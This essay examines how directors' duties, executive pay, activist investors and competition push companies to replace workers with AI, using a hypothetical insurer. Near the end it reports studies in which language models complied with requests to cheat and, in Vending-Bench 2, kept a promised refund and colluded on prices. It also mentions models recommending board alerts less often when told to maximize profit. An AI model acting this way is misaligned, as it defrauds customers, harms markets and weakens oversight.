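No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). In the nearest case, a judge dismissed a shareholder's suit against a telecommunications company whose parent allegedly pooled its customers' data to train AI (Law360, *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile*, 2024). The shareholder had not shown that the board was unable to judge the claim impartially.

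Other suits are pending. On November 11, 2026, an Alphabet shareholder sued 13 of the company's directors and officers in a California federal court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026). He accuses them of pursuing a strategy of training AI on pirated works and on people's voiceprints. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes a similar suit against Apple's directors and executives. In both suits, shareholders accuse boards of breaking the law to build AI, so even a victory would be little guide to how courts would treat boards that lawfully use AI to replace staff.

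Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes it difficult to monitor them or work out afterwards what went wrong. This opacity could help directors, because it is hard to show that a board ignored a warning if it received none it could recognize. In So's experiment with a fictional manufacturer, language models recommended alerting the board less often when told to maximize profit, which adds to the concern that boards may not be warned. A court could respond by expecting more careful reporting from companies that use opaque systems in essential work, but none has yet.

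Companies face a more immediate legal risk from what they tell investors about AI. In a case covered by Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*, investors allege that CVS Health concealed how much of its profitability came from using AI. A New York judge let part of the case proceed. Disclosure rules give investors a claim of their own that does not depend on the business judgment rule. These rules push companies to describe their use of AI truthfully but do not limit what they use it for.

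### Whether failing to adopt AI could be a breach

A duty to adopt AI would make the first link much stronger, because boards would have to automate whenever automation looked profitable. Ahern considers the possibility of such a duty but finds few ways for a shareholder to enforce it.

Irish and British courts normally ask only whether directors honestly believed they were serving the company. Ahern identifies two exceptions. The first applies when a director never considered the company's interests, and the court then asks what an honest and intelligent person in the same position could have believed. The second involves bad faith or concealment. Ahern's example is the chair of a technology committee who hides known problems with an AI system while the board is deciding whether to extend its use.

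Ahern asks whether directors who refuse even to take advice about AI could be doing something serious enough to breach their duty to act in the company's best interests. She concludes that, unless the directors acted in bad faith, a shareholder would do better to rely on the separate duty of care and skill, which courts judge partly by what a reasonable director would do. A claim for breach of that duty is riskier for directors in Britain than in Delaware, because a British company cannot excuse its directors in advance from liability for negligence.

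The shareholder would still need a judge's permission to continue the claim. In 2023 the environmental group ClientEarth, which owned shares in Shell, failed to get permission to challenge the company's handling of climate risk. Ahern cites the case as showing that courts treat weighing competing considerations as a commercial decision for directors.

Ahern notes that some companies struggle to find any value in AI, so a considered decision to wait is easy to defend. The insurer's directors would be in a weaker position if they had gone five years without discussing AI and had forgone as much as $150 million. Even then, a Delaware charter clause would protect them from damages unless they knew that they were neglecting their duty. Shareholders probably could not recover money from the directors, but they could vote them out or sell their own shares.

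### SB 21 and SB 29

Two statutes from 2025 give directors and controlling shareholders further protection. A controlling shareholder, often a company's founder, has enough votes to decide who sits on the board.

Delaware's Senate Bill 21, which became law on March 25, 2025, covers transactions in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. Courts traditionally applied a test of fairness to these transactions instead of the business judgment rule. The law offers safe harbors, which are procedures that protect a transaction from both damages and court orders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) explains that different safe harbors apply to directors' transactions, to most transactions with controlling shareholders, and to those in which a controlling shareholder takes the company private. To qualify, most transactions with a controlling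 shareholder need approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders, while taking the company private requires both.

Courts have already tested the law several times:

- In *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it as constitutional, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) reports.
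- In June 2026 a judge applied its stronger presumption that directors are independent to the first step of a derivative suit, according to A&O Shearman. That could help boards in cases that have nothing to do with a controlling shareholder.
- In the Whole Earth case in August, the safe harbors failed because the board may have been grossly negligent and had allegedly misinformed shareholders.
- On December 4 a judge dismissed a challenge to the investment firm Silver Lake's purchase of the software company Zuora, which had followed the required procedures, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026).

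The most disputed ruling concerns Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Its founders wanted a new share structure that would let them keep control even if they sold their holdings down to 2 percent of the stock, according to lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare's Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster blocked the plan. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that he found a reasonable chance that the committee that approved it had acted to appease the founders rather than to benefit the company.

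Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, object that Laster stretched the meaning of bad faith after accepting that the directors were independent and had not been negligent. They say Delaware courts had long limited bad faith to knowing misconduct. *Stone v. Ritter* and the Boeing ruling give their objection some support. But a safe harbor would protect other shareholders very little if a committee could satisfy it while trying to please the founders. The case is now on appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court, whose ruling will affect how much SB 21 protects founders.

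Texas went further with Senate Bill 29, which took effect on May 14, 2025, and writes the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies. To overcome the rule, a shareholder must prove both a breach of duty and either fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The bill also lets a company bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set share of its stock, up to 3 percent.

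Southwest Airlines adopted the 3 percent threshold two days after the law took effect. Shareholder Vladimir Gusinsky had already written to the board to complain about its decision to end free checked bags, which the activist investor Elliott had sought. He owned 100 of about 491 million shares, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026), and would have needed about 14.7 million to bring a derivative suit. A federal judge dismissed his suit in March 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* notes that his earlier letter did not help him, because only a formal complaint begins a suit.

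### Power and controlling shareholders

The law professor Christine Hurt argues in *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy* that these changes are replacing shareholder primacy with the primacy of controlling shareholders. When Tesla adopted the 3 percent threshold, a stake of that size was worth $32.5 billion. Hurt writes that the asset manager Vanguard was the only outside shareholder large enough to sue, and that research shows such institutions do not bring derivative suits. She concludes that a limit like this "has the same effect as eliminating fiduciary duties entirely."

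That goes somewhat too far, since shareholders can still sue over misleading disclosures and regulators can still act. The Cloudflare ruling also shows that some judges will resist founders even under the new law. But Hurt is right that a duty means less if almost nobody can enforce it. Other companies have also followed Tesla to Texas, including Exxon, Dell and Coinbase (Lipton 2026, *Anti-Woke Corporate Governance*).

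The new statutes make little difference to a decision like Option A, which the business judgment rule already protected. They matter more when one shareholder controls the board. Suppose a founder owns 2 percent of the insurer's stock but controls its votes, and wants to use the $30 million from Option A to buy a competitor instead of paying dividends. The founder gives up only $600,000 in dividends, while the other shareholders give up $29.4 million. Henry Ford similarly wanted to expand while the Dodge brothers wanted cash. Weaker duties to shareholders can therefore lead to more accumulation.

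They can also have the opposite effect. Lipton observes that managers who answer less to shareholders may be freer to pursue social ends, but may also build up "oligarchic wealth and power." A founder with secure control could keep all 400 claims handlers for life, or replace them all to gain more wealth and power. The outcome would depend heavily on the founder's aims.

### How far the first link holds

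The law in Delaware and Britain broadly sets shareholders' financial interests as directors' first goal, but courts mostly don't make directors put those interests first. A board may use AI to pursue profit above everything else, as long as it obeys other laws, but the law rarely requires it to. The main exception is the sale of a company for cash. Even then, the judge in the Whole Earth case said that a shareholder must show gross negligence or bad faith to defeat the new safe harbor.

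Directors who say the law forced them to replace their claims handlers are therefore usually wrong. Their own pay, pressure from investors, or competition is a more likely explanation.

The best reply builds on the point in Lipton's 2019 article that beliefs about corporate purpose affect directors. Most directors want to act lawfully, and they learn about their duties from lawyers who tell them what they should do as well as what they could get away with. The legal scholar Edward Rock argued in 1997 that Delaware judges influence boards largely through their written opinions, which praise or criticize directors even when nobody has to pay. A director who remembers what happened to craigslist's founders might reject Option B without asking whether a court would object.

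Norms can also favor employees. Ahern argues that directors learn what their duty means from public expectations and governance codes as well as from court cases. Britain's code for listed companies, for instance, calls for boards to give workers a voice through a director or an advisory panel. A British board that takes the code seriously might hear from the claims handlers before it votes, but it could still choose Option A.

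It is hard to tell how strong these norms are. One test would be to compare similar insurers in Ireland, Britain and India, where the statutes give employees different weight but rarely let them sue. If the insurers all automated claims at the same pace, the wording of the duty would probably matter little, even as a norm.

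## How pay, activist investors and share prices press on boards

A board that favors employees is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over it, but if the share price disappoints investors, directors can lose their seats and executives can lose millions of dollars. Because shareholders elect the directors, they can get a board to make changes that a court would not order. They also influence directors and executives through executive pay and the price at which they trade the company's shares.

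### How a performance-share award pays out

Listed companies usually pay senior executives partly in shares, so that executives gain and lose along with investors. Many use performance shares. The company promises a target number of shares and waits, usually three years, before it decides how many to hand over. The decision often depends on total shareholder return, which is what an investor earned on one share over the period:

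*total shareholder return = (final price − starting price + dividends) ÷ starting price*

The company ranks its return against those of similar companies, and the rank sets a payout percentage. Under a typical schedule, executives receive nothing if the company ranks below the 25th percentile, 50 percent of the target at the 25th, 100 percent at the 50th and 200 percent at the 75th or higher. Ranks in between earn a proportionate amount. Then:

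*value of the award = target shares × payout percentage × final price*

Suppose the hypothetical insurer has 60 million shares trading at $50, and its chief executive has a target of 100,000 shares. If investors value savings the way the bidder did in the earlier takeover example, choosing Option A (AI settles claims) over Option B (handlers keep their jobs) adds $180 million to the company's value, or $3 a share. The ranks below are assumptions.

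| After three years | Option B | Option A |
|---|---|---|
| Final share price | $57 | $60 |
| Dividends per share | $3 | $3 |
| Total shareholder return | 20% | 26% |
| Rank among similar companies | 55th percentile | 65th percentile |
| Payout percentage | 120% | 160% |
| Value of the award | $6.84 million | $9.6 million |

Under Option A, the share price is about 5 percent higher but the chief executive's award is worth 40 percent more, because a higher price increases both the number of shares in the award and the value of each.

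The three-year period matters too. Even in the earlier forecast where Option B catches up after ten years, it earns only $48 million in the first three, compared with $90 million for Option A. If investors trusted the ten-year forecast, they would already pay more for the shares under Option B, and the award would favor B. But outsiders can count job cuts more easily than they can predict customer loyalty, so an award like this favors benefits investors can see.

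A board could also reward the use of AI directly, for example by paying executives a bonus if software settles 60 percent of claims by December. Executives would then gain from automation even if it lowered profit, so the target could push them to automate more than shareholder primacy would.

### Managers with business degrees

Executives may also favor shareholders because they have learned to. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) studied what happened when a chief executive with a business degree took over from one without. Its data covered about 9,900 listed American companies and both listed and private Danish companies.

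Within five years of a manager with a business degree taking over, workers' pay was 6 percent lower in the United States, and 3 percent lower in Denmark, than it would have been under a manager without one. The share of the company's output that went to workers fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. Profit rose relative to assets, but output, employment and investment grew no faster. The managers therefore seem to have raised profit mainly by spending less on labor. The lack of extra investment counts against the idea that a stronger focus on shareholders leads companies to invest more.

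A company in trouble might hire a business graduate as chief executive to cut costs, and the trouble would then explain the lower pay. To test this, Acemoglu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the previous chief executive had retired or died. They also used the fact that American boards with more MBA holders were more likely to choose a business graduate when a chief executive retired. Both tests gave similar results.

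In the same study, when foreign demand for a Danish company's products rose for reasons outside its control, managers without business degrees shared some of the gain with workers. A 10 percent rise in profit per worker raised wages at their companies by 1.1 percent. Managers with business degrees shared none of the gain. When foreign demand fell, the two groups behaved alike.

Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to business schools teaching managers to maximize shareholder value and remove unnecessary costs. In their annual reports, business managers emphasized both ideas more than their predecessors had. The study can't fully separate the effects of the two ideas. But in each country both groups of managers worked under the same company law, so directors' duties cannot by themselves explain why the two groups treated workers differently.

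### Activist investors and takeovers

An activist investor buys a stake in a company and campaigns for changes. It may talk to managers privately, criticize them in public or start a proxy fight, in which it asks shareholders to elect its own candidates to the board. Bill Ackman won a proxy fight at the railroad Canadian Pacific and appointed a new chief executive. In December 2012 the company announced 4,500 job cuts, 23 percent of its workforce, as Falato, Kim and von Wachter recount in *Shareholder Power and the Decline of Labor* (2022).

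A takeover is a stronger threat, because a buyer can replace the whole board. A low share price makes a company cheaper to buy, so directors who want to stay independent have reason to keep the price up. But a bidder usually has to offer well above the market price, often by 20 percent or more, so the $3 a share that the insurer forgoes by choosing Option B would not attract a bidder on its own. A board that had passed up many such savings would be more exposed to a takeover.

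An activist needs less money but also gains less. If it owned 5 percent of the insurer's shares and Option A raised the price by $3, it would make $9 million. Other shareholders would make $171 million without paying for the campaign. The activist would go ahead only if it expected to spend less than $9 million or to win other changes.

Falato and colleagues measured how powerful investors affect jobs and pay across the American economy. They used census records of workplaces belonging to listed companies from 1982 to 2015, with more than seven million yearly observations. They focused on institutional investors that own more than 5 percent of a company, because large owners gain more from pressing managers and can do so more easily.

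Such investors might choose companies that are already shrinking, so the study compared two groups of workplaces. In the first, large holders had increased their combined stake in the parent company by at least 5 percentage points. In the second, institutions as a whole had increased their stake by as much, but large holders had not. Jobs and payroll followed similar paths in both groups before the increases. Five years later, jobs and payroll were each about 2.5 percent lower in the first group than in the second.

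Other results suggest that bargaining power was the reason:

- **Type of investor.** Activists had by far the largest association with lower employment and payroll. Funds that broadly track an index had none, and if anything the reverse.
- **Unions.** In industries without unions, a rise of 10 percentage points in the largest investor's stake went with 4.1 percent fewer jobs. In heavily unionized industries the figure was 0.7 percent.
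- **Productivity.** Revenue per worker fell at first and then recovered, but did not end up higher. Shareholders' returns rose, so they seem to have gained largely at workers' expense.

The effect on jobs is less certain than the effect on pay. When the study gave larger workplaces more weight, the link with employment growth mostly disappeared, but pay still grew more slowly.

Executives do not necessarily gain from this pressure either. In the Chicago Fed's *Shareholder Power and Workers' Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), Kim followed individual employees for six years after large investors increased their stakes. Ordinary employees lost a total of 10 percent of one year's pay, or less than 2 percent a year, while the highest-paid person at each company, whom Kim treats as the chief executive, lost 63 percent of a year's pay. Powerful investors therefore seem to restrain executives' pay as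 well as workers'. A chief executive may cut jobs, even if his own pay suffers, because investors could otherwise replace him.

Kim estimates that the growth of large shareholders explains 38 percent of the fall in labor's share of American output between 1980 and 2023. The 2022 study's estimate was about a quarter, for an earlier period and with a different measure. Both estimates are rough because they extend results from individual workplaces to the whole economy, and people who lose jobs at one company may find work at another.

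### Whether activists make companies more productive

Brav, Jiang and Kim (2011), in *The Real Effects of Hedge Fund Activism*, give a more favorable account of activists. They matched campaigns by hedge funds between 1994 and 2007 with census data on factories. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that can take large stakes in a few companies. Within three years of a campaign's start, output per hour of work rose by 8 to 9 percent at the target companies' factories. Hourly pay rose by only about 1 percent and working hours fell, but both changes could have been chance.

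Hedge funds might have picked companies that were about to improve anyway. Brav and colleagues tested this using an American rule that requires an investor with more than 5 percent of a company to file one form if it plans to influence control and another if it doesn't. They found 199 cases in which a fund kept the same stake but switched to the form for influencing control. Those companies improved more than companies whose funds did not switch, which suggests that the campaigns themselves had an effect.

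Factories also spent more on information technology after an activist arrived, and those that spent more became more productive. Of the findings from the three labor studies, this one is the most relevant to AI. It suggests that an activist might push the insurer toward Option A, and that the company might become more efficient while its workers received little of the gain.

The two studies of investors have different findings on productivity, possibly because Brav and colleagues examined factories owned by companies that hedge funds had targeted for change, while Falato and colleagues examined many industries and every kind of large institution. A hedge fund with a specific plan for a badly run factory may raise productivity more than a typical large shareholder does. But both studies found that shareholders kept most of the benefit. Both also used data from before current AI, so they show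 how investors can affect workers but not how large the effect would be today.

In Governance Intelligence's *How activist investors could turn AI use into a governance test* (2026), Nithya Das of Diligent, which sells software to boards, predicts that activist investors will ask whether directors use AI well in their own work, such as comparing their company with its peers. She gives no example of such a campaign and does not predict demands to replace staff. But an activist with enough votes could get Option A without a new legal theory.

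### How share prices respond to AI layoffs

Boards would feel pressure to replace people with AI if investors reliably rewarded other companies for doing so, but the evidence for such a reward is weak. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, describes how he and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American listed companies over five years. On average, share prices hardly moved when a company announced layoffs because of AI, though some companies, such as the payments company Block, did see a jump.

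An average near zero doesn't prove that investors were indifferent, since they may have already expected the cuts or read a layoff as a sign of weak sales as well as lower costs. Ma's own explanation is that layoffs frighten the remaining staff, who then use AI less well. Employees' online reviews were much more negative when they mentioned AI, and companies whose workers disliked AI more tended to be less productive. But causation could run the other way, since people at a struggling company have more reason to fear replacement.

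Another widely reported figure is weak evidence that investors punish AI layoffs. CNBC followed 23 large companies that had linked job cuts to AI, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). By May 15, 2026, 13 of them traded below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25 percent. That average leaves out the other ten companies, and 13 out of 23 is close to the half expected by chance. A fall over several months may also have little to do with the layoffs. Salesforce was down about 32 percent, but investors could have had many other reasons to sell a software company's shares.

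Boards may feel pressure to cut staff even if cuts don't reliably bring a reward. Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to do it. Some companies in his research cut staff before investing, to free up money for AI, so people lost their jobs before AI could do their work.

### Announced and actual replacement

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Moadel's *AI Layoffs Already Have Surpassed Last Year's Total* (2026), the firm linked more than 87,000 cuts to AI in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. In May, AI was the most common reason for the third month in a row, according to Revell's *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). In October, Human Resources Director's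 *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gave a higher count but reported that labor data did not support employers' explanation. Those 112,713 cuts equal less than a tenth of 1 percent of American jobs.

Employers have a reason to overstate AI's role in layoffs, because investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it hired too many people. Critics call this AI washing. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman has acknowledged that technology executives do this. Cisco announced nearly 4,000 job cuts on the day it reported record revenue, and its chief executive praised the discipline to "continuously shift investment." Arab Times (2026) points out that it is hard to know whether AI drives such cuts or is just the explanation a company wants Wall Street to hear.

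Companies have also reversed some of the cuts. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated systems to replace veteran engineers, but quality disappointed and it rehired engineers to train the systems. The research firm Forrester says that 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, as Stan reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (2026). Forrester expects companies to reverse half of those layoffs, but by hiring abroad or at lower wages, which would do little for the people who lost their jobs. Mistakes like Ford's may become rarer as AI improves.

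Counts of announced layoffs can also miss cases where AI replaces workers, because a company can stop hiring instead of laying people off. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* cites a Yale publication reporting that early-career employment in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by up to 16 percent. The insurer could phase out its 400 claims handlers over several years by not replacing those who leave. It would eventually get much of Option A's saving without appearing in Challenger's figures.

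### Competition as the rival explanation

A company might replace staff with AI simply because its competitors do. If a rival cut its costs and lowered its premiums, an insurer would lose customers whatever its directors believed about shareholders. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the argument of Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI. McManus warns cautious executives that their competitors won't wait, and cites a survey in which 65 percent of listed companies' directors ranked AI as the top issue on the board's agenda. He earns his living from boards that want to move faster, but competition does put pressure on companies, even without a legal duty to shareholders.

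Comparing companies with different owners could help separate the effects of investor pressure from those of competition. Most companies face competitors, but investor pressure varies with who owns them.

| Owner | Pressure on managers other than competition |
|---|---|
| Many shareholders in a listed company | Share awards, activists, takeover bids and the share price |
| A founder who controls a listed company | The founder's wishes and wealth; activists cannot win a vote |
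| A private equity fund, which buys companies to sell later | One owner who wants a profitable sale and can replace managers quickly |
| A family | The family's wishes, which may include keeping jobs |
| Customers or workers in a cooperative or mutual company | Members' wishes; no share price |
| The state | Politicians, who may want savings or jobs |

Insurance would suit such a comparison because some insurers are mutual companies, owned by their policyholders. If mutual insurers replaced claims handlers as quickly as listed insurers of similar size, competition or the technology would be the more likely cause. If they moved more slowly, pressure from shareholders would look more important, although policyholders might also want Option A if it lowered their premiums. Comparing all listed companies with all private ones would be less informative, since listed companies are usually larger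 and can spread the cost of an AI system over more work.

We don't yet know whether ownership changes how companies adopt AI, but the older studies offer some clues. Falato and colleagues compared workplaces within the same industry and year, so competition that affected a whole industry equally can't explain why jobs and pay fell where large investors gained power. Acemoglu and colleagues found lower wages under business managers in a Danish sample that included private companies, so managers can put profit ahead of wages even without a share price.

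The clues from these three studies are mostly about jobs and pay. Apart from the rise in spending on information technology after hedge-fund campaigns, they offer little evidence on whether investors make companies automate sooner. Competition could push the insurer to adopt AI under any kind of owner, but shareholder pressure could still reduce what the remaining employees gain from the technology.

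## From a board's targets to the goals given to AI systems

Whatever a board's reason for seeking higher profit, its aim passes through several managers before anyone writes an instruction for an AI system. Each manager replaces the aim with a narrower one that is easier to measure but leaves out part of the original.

### How a return target becomes an instruction

Investors often judge an insurer by its return on equity, which is a year's profit divided by the money shareholders have in the business. The hypothetical insurer earns $300 million a year on $2.5 billion of equity, a return of 12 percent, and its board sets a target of 13.2 percent. Ignoring tax, meeting that target would take another $30 million of profit, the amount that Option A (AI settles claims) would save.

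AI isn't part of the target. The board could reach the same figure by spending about $227 million on share buybacks, because the company would then earn nearly the same profit on less equity. Suppose the finance director instead asks the claims department to save the whole $30 million.

The department settles 600,000 claims a year. It pays an average of $2,000 on each, and its handlers cost another $50 per claim. The head of claims therefore receives a target of cutting the total cost of a claim from $2,050 to $2,000, and someone in the department configures the AI system to meet it.

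| Who sets the goal | Goal | What the goal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Raise return on equity from 12 to 13.2 percent | Benefits to customers and employees that never reach profit |
| Finance director | Cut the claims department's costs by $30 million a year | Premiums from customers who stay because the insurer pays promptly |
| Head of claims | Cut the cost per claim from $2,050 to $2,000 | Whether the insurer owed the money, and lawsuits that the legal department pays for |
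| Person who configures the system | Settle every claim for the least the policy allows | The reason for the target, and so the cases in which a low payment would defeat it |

The head of claims can reach the target of $2,000 per claim by replacing the handlers. He can also reach it by keeping every handler and paying out 2.5 percent less, the amount the insurer would save by refusing 15,000 valid claims a year. The cost per claim would be the same either way. The target also rules out Option B, in which handlers keep their jobs and work with AI, even if the board would have preferred it. Option B saves $12 million, which lowers the cost per claim only to $2,030.

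Some of what a cost target leaves out matters to shareholders too. Customers who leave after a bad experience reduce the sales department's figures, and lawsuits are charged to the legal department's budget, so neither affects the cost per claim. A harsh instruction can therefore come from poor measurement rather than from shareholder primacy. A board that cared about customers but set the same cost target might end up with the same instruction.

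### An instruction to pay valid claims within five days

The insurer could instead tell the system to pay every valid claim correctly within five days and to send a handler any claim it cannot decide.

For example, a storm might tear tiles off a 20-year-old roof, and the repair might cost $8,000. The policy covers storm damage but not wear, and the photographs don't clearly show how much of the damage was old. A system told to settle for the least the policy allows might offer $5,000 and leave it to the customer to object. One told to pay correctly would have to estimate the storm's share as accurately as it could, or send the claim to a handler.

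The second instruction could also go wrong, because the system could meet the deadline by approving doubtful claims. If it paid 12,000 invalid claims a year that handlers would have caught, the insurer would lose $24 million, and honest customers would probably pay for some of that through higher premiums. The insurer would need people to recheck a random sample of decisions for both wrongly approved and wrongly denied claims.

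Directors' duties permit either instruction, even if the board cares only about profit.

### Limits from law, contracts and AI providers

An insurance policy is a contract, so an instruction to pay the least it allows does no harm when the policy is clear about what the insurer owes. The instruction matters in doubtful cases, such as the roof, and when customers don't know what they are owed.

Insurance law limits what insurers may do in such cases. Most American states prohibit insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 adds a promise to every policy that the insurer will pay valid claims within a reasonable time. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other licensed professional, rather than AI alone, to decide whether a health insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

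How well such laws work depends on how many customers contest refusals. Suppose the insurer refuses a valid $2,000 claim and, if the customer contests the refusal, must pay the $2,000 plus $3,000 in costs and penalties. Refusing saves money on average unless at least 40 percent of customers contest. If the extra costs were $18,000, refusing would stop saving money once 10 percent contested. The head of claims has even less reason to worry about contested refusals, because the legal department pays the extra costs.

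AI providers add their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in insurance and several other fields without human review. Anthropic's policy, revised in September 2025, lists insurance claims among the high-risk uses for which a qualified professional must review the system's output before it reaches a consumer. An insurer using either company's models would breach its contract if it carried out Option A without keeping some reviewers. An insurer that ran a downloadable model on its own computers could avoid these rules.

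Human review may not change much if there are few reviewers. If 20 people stayed on to check 600,000 claims a year, each would have to check about 120 every working day, or one every four minutes. They would also report to a head of claims who has a cost target.

These limits prohibit certain actions, such as refusing a claim without investigating it, but the company may still pursue its target of a low cost per claim in every other way. In Germany, the works council may also have a say over the tool.

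### What companies use AI for

Companies rarely publish the instructions they give to AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from AI suppliers. Anthropic's Economic Index samples the requests sent to its Claude models and sorts them by task. Businesses often use Claude through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests.

Anthropic first examined this business traffic in September 2025 and classified 77 percent of it as automation, in which Claude completes a task with little or no human input. Anthropic (2026) reported that computing and mathematical tasks made up 46 percent of API traffic in November 2025. Fixing software errors made up one in ten records. Office and administrative work, such as processing documents and managing email, had risen by 3 percentage points to 13 percent.

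The next edition, by Anthropic (2026), covered a week in February 2026. Automation had fallen sharply as a share of API traffic, but two kinds of automated work had at least doubled their share in three months. These were sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, and trading, such as monitoring markets and proposing investments. Automated help with billing and payments was also common.

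These logs record tasks but not their purposes. A software fix might be meant to make claims cheaper to process, support a new product or prevent an accident. Automation here refers to how a person and a system divide a task, and does not mean that anyone lost a job.

Surveys and interviews come closer to showing why people use AI. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage in May and June 2026. 86 percent reported working faster, 82 percent being able to take on a wider range of work, and 69 percent better quality. Only 27 percent reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought. But these were individual users describing their own work, not companies describing their aims. About 30 percent of them had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

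Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, while 7 percent benefited employees directly and 1 percent gave them more rest. One executive found that staff would not reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs.

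*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of American companies that are customers of Anthropic. Two-thirds of them were hiring less because of AI, and nine had cut outsourced work such as customer service. Only two had abolished jobs through automation and laid people off. The results may not hold for other businesses, because the researchers chose the companies for their variety rather than to represent the economy.

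The interviews are evidence against the idea that companies use AI mainly to cut costs, but not against the idea that they use it for profit, because selling more also raises profit. A tally of uses also gives a small saving on legal fees the same weight as a large cut in hiring. All of these figures come from a supplier that benefits when AI appears to be productive and to cause few layoffs.

Executives' own accounts are broadly similar. In *Boardroom AI talks turn from job cuts to cyber threats* (Revell, 2026), the US head of the accounting firm KPMG says his conversations with chief executives about AI now center on transforming the business and on cyber risk, both areas in which KPMG sells advice.

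### How people delegate a vague goal

A manager who would never tell an employee to cheat customers might still set a goal that leads to cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

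The first experiment divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported their own rolls, and about 95 percent of them were honest. The others left the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

- About 75 percent were honest when they had to write down which number the machine should report for each roll.
- About 50 percent were honest when they chose a set of example reports to train the machine.
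- About 15 percent were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit."

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out how. Some of those who turned the dial toward profit may not have thought of it as lying, and only a few cents were at stake. But a target for cost per claim is ambiguous in the same way, because the head of claims can set it without writing that the system should refuse valid claims.

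Köbis and colleagues mention a real rent-setting algorithm that its maker marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price." The US Justice Department sued the company, RealPage, in August 2024, accusing it of helping landlords fix prices.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They asked the model to cheat no more often than they asked the person. When people asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent. Many human agents instead reported the rolls honestly, even though refusing to cheat cost them money.

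The result held in a more realistic game, in which participants had to declare income and pay a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 percent of requests to declare nothing. Across the two games, human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat fully.

The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. General warnings, such as a reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness, helped less. By analogy, the insurer would do better to forbid its system from reducing valid claims than to tell it to treat customers fairly, but it would need a separate ban for each kind of abuse it could foresee.

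All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about people should hold for longer because it depends on how they give instructions. The finding about human agents also matters for the choice between Options A and B, because a claims handler can object to an order to underpay and Option A removes 400 people who might do so.

### AI agents told to make money

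Other researchers have given AI systems a business to run. The first well-known test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had language models operate a simulated vending machine. It measured whether a model could stay coherent over a long job made up of simple tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices. Models' performance often got worse as the simulation went on.

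Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena in which several agents compete, each running one vending machine. Vending-Bench 2 instructs the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average. Some of its methods would have been illegal or dishonest in a real business. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in the Arena it persuaded its competitors to agree on prices.

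Many similar tests followed. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending operations across several sites, lists simulations of a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online stores that share a warehouse. It notes that such tests measure success mainly by how much money the agent ends up with, which reveals little about why the agent succeeded. An agent that fails to pay a refund it owes scores higher on a test of that kind, so training models to score well on it could teach them to withhold refunds.

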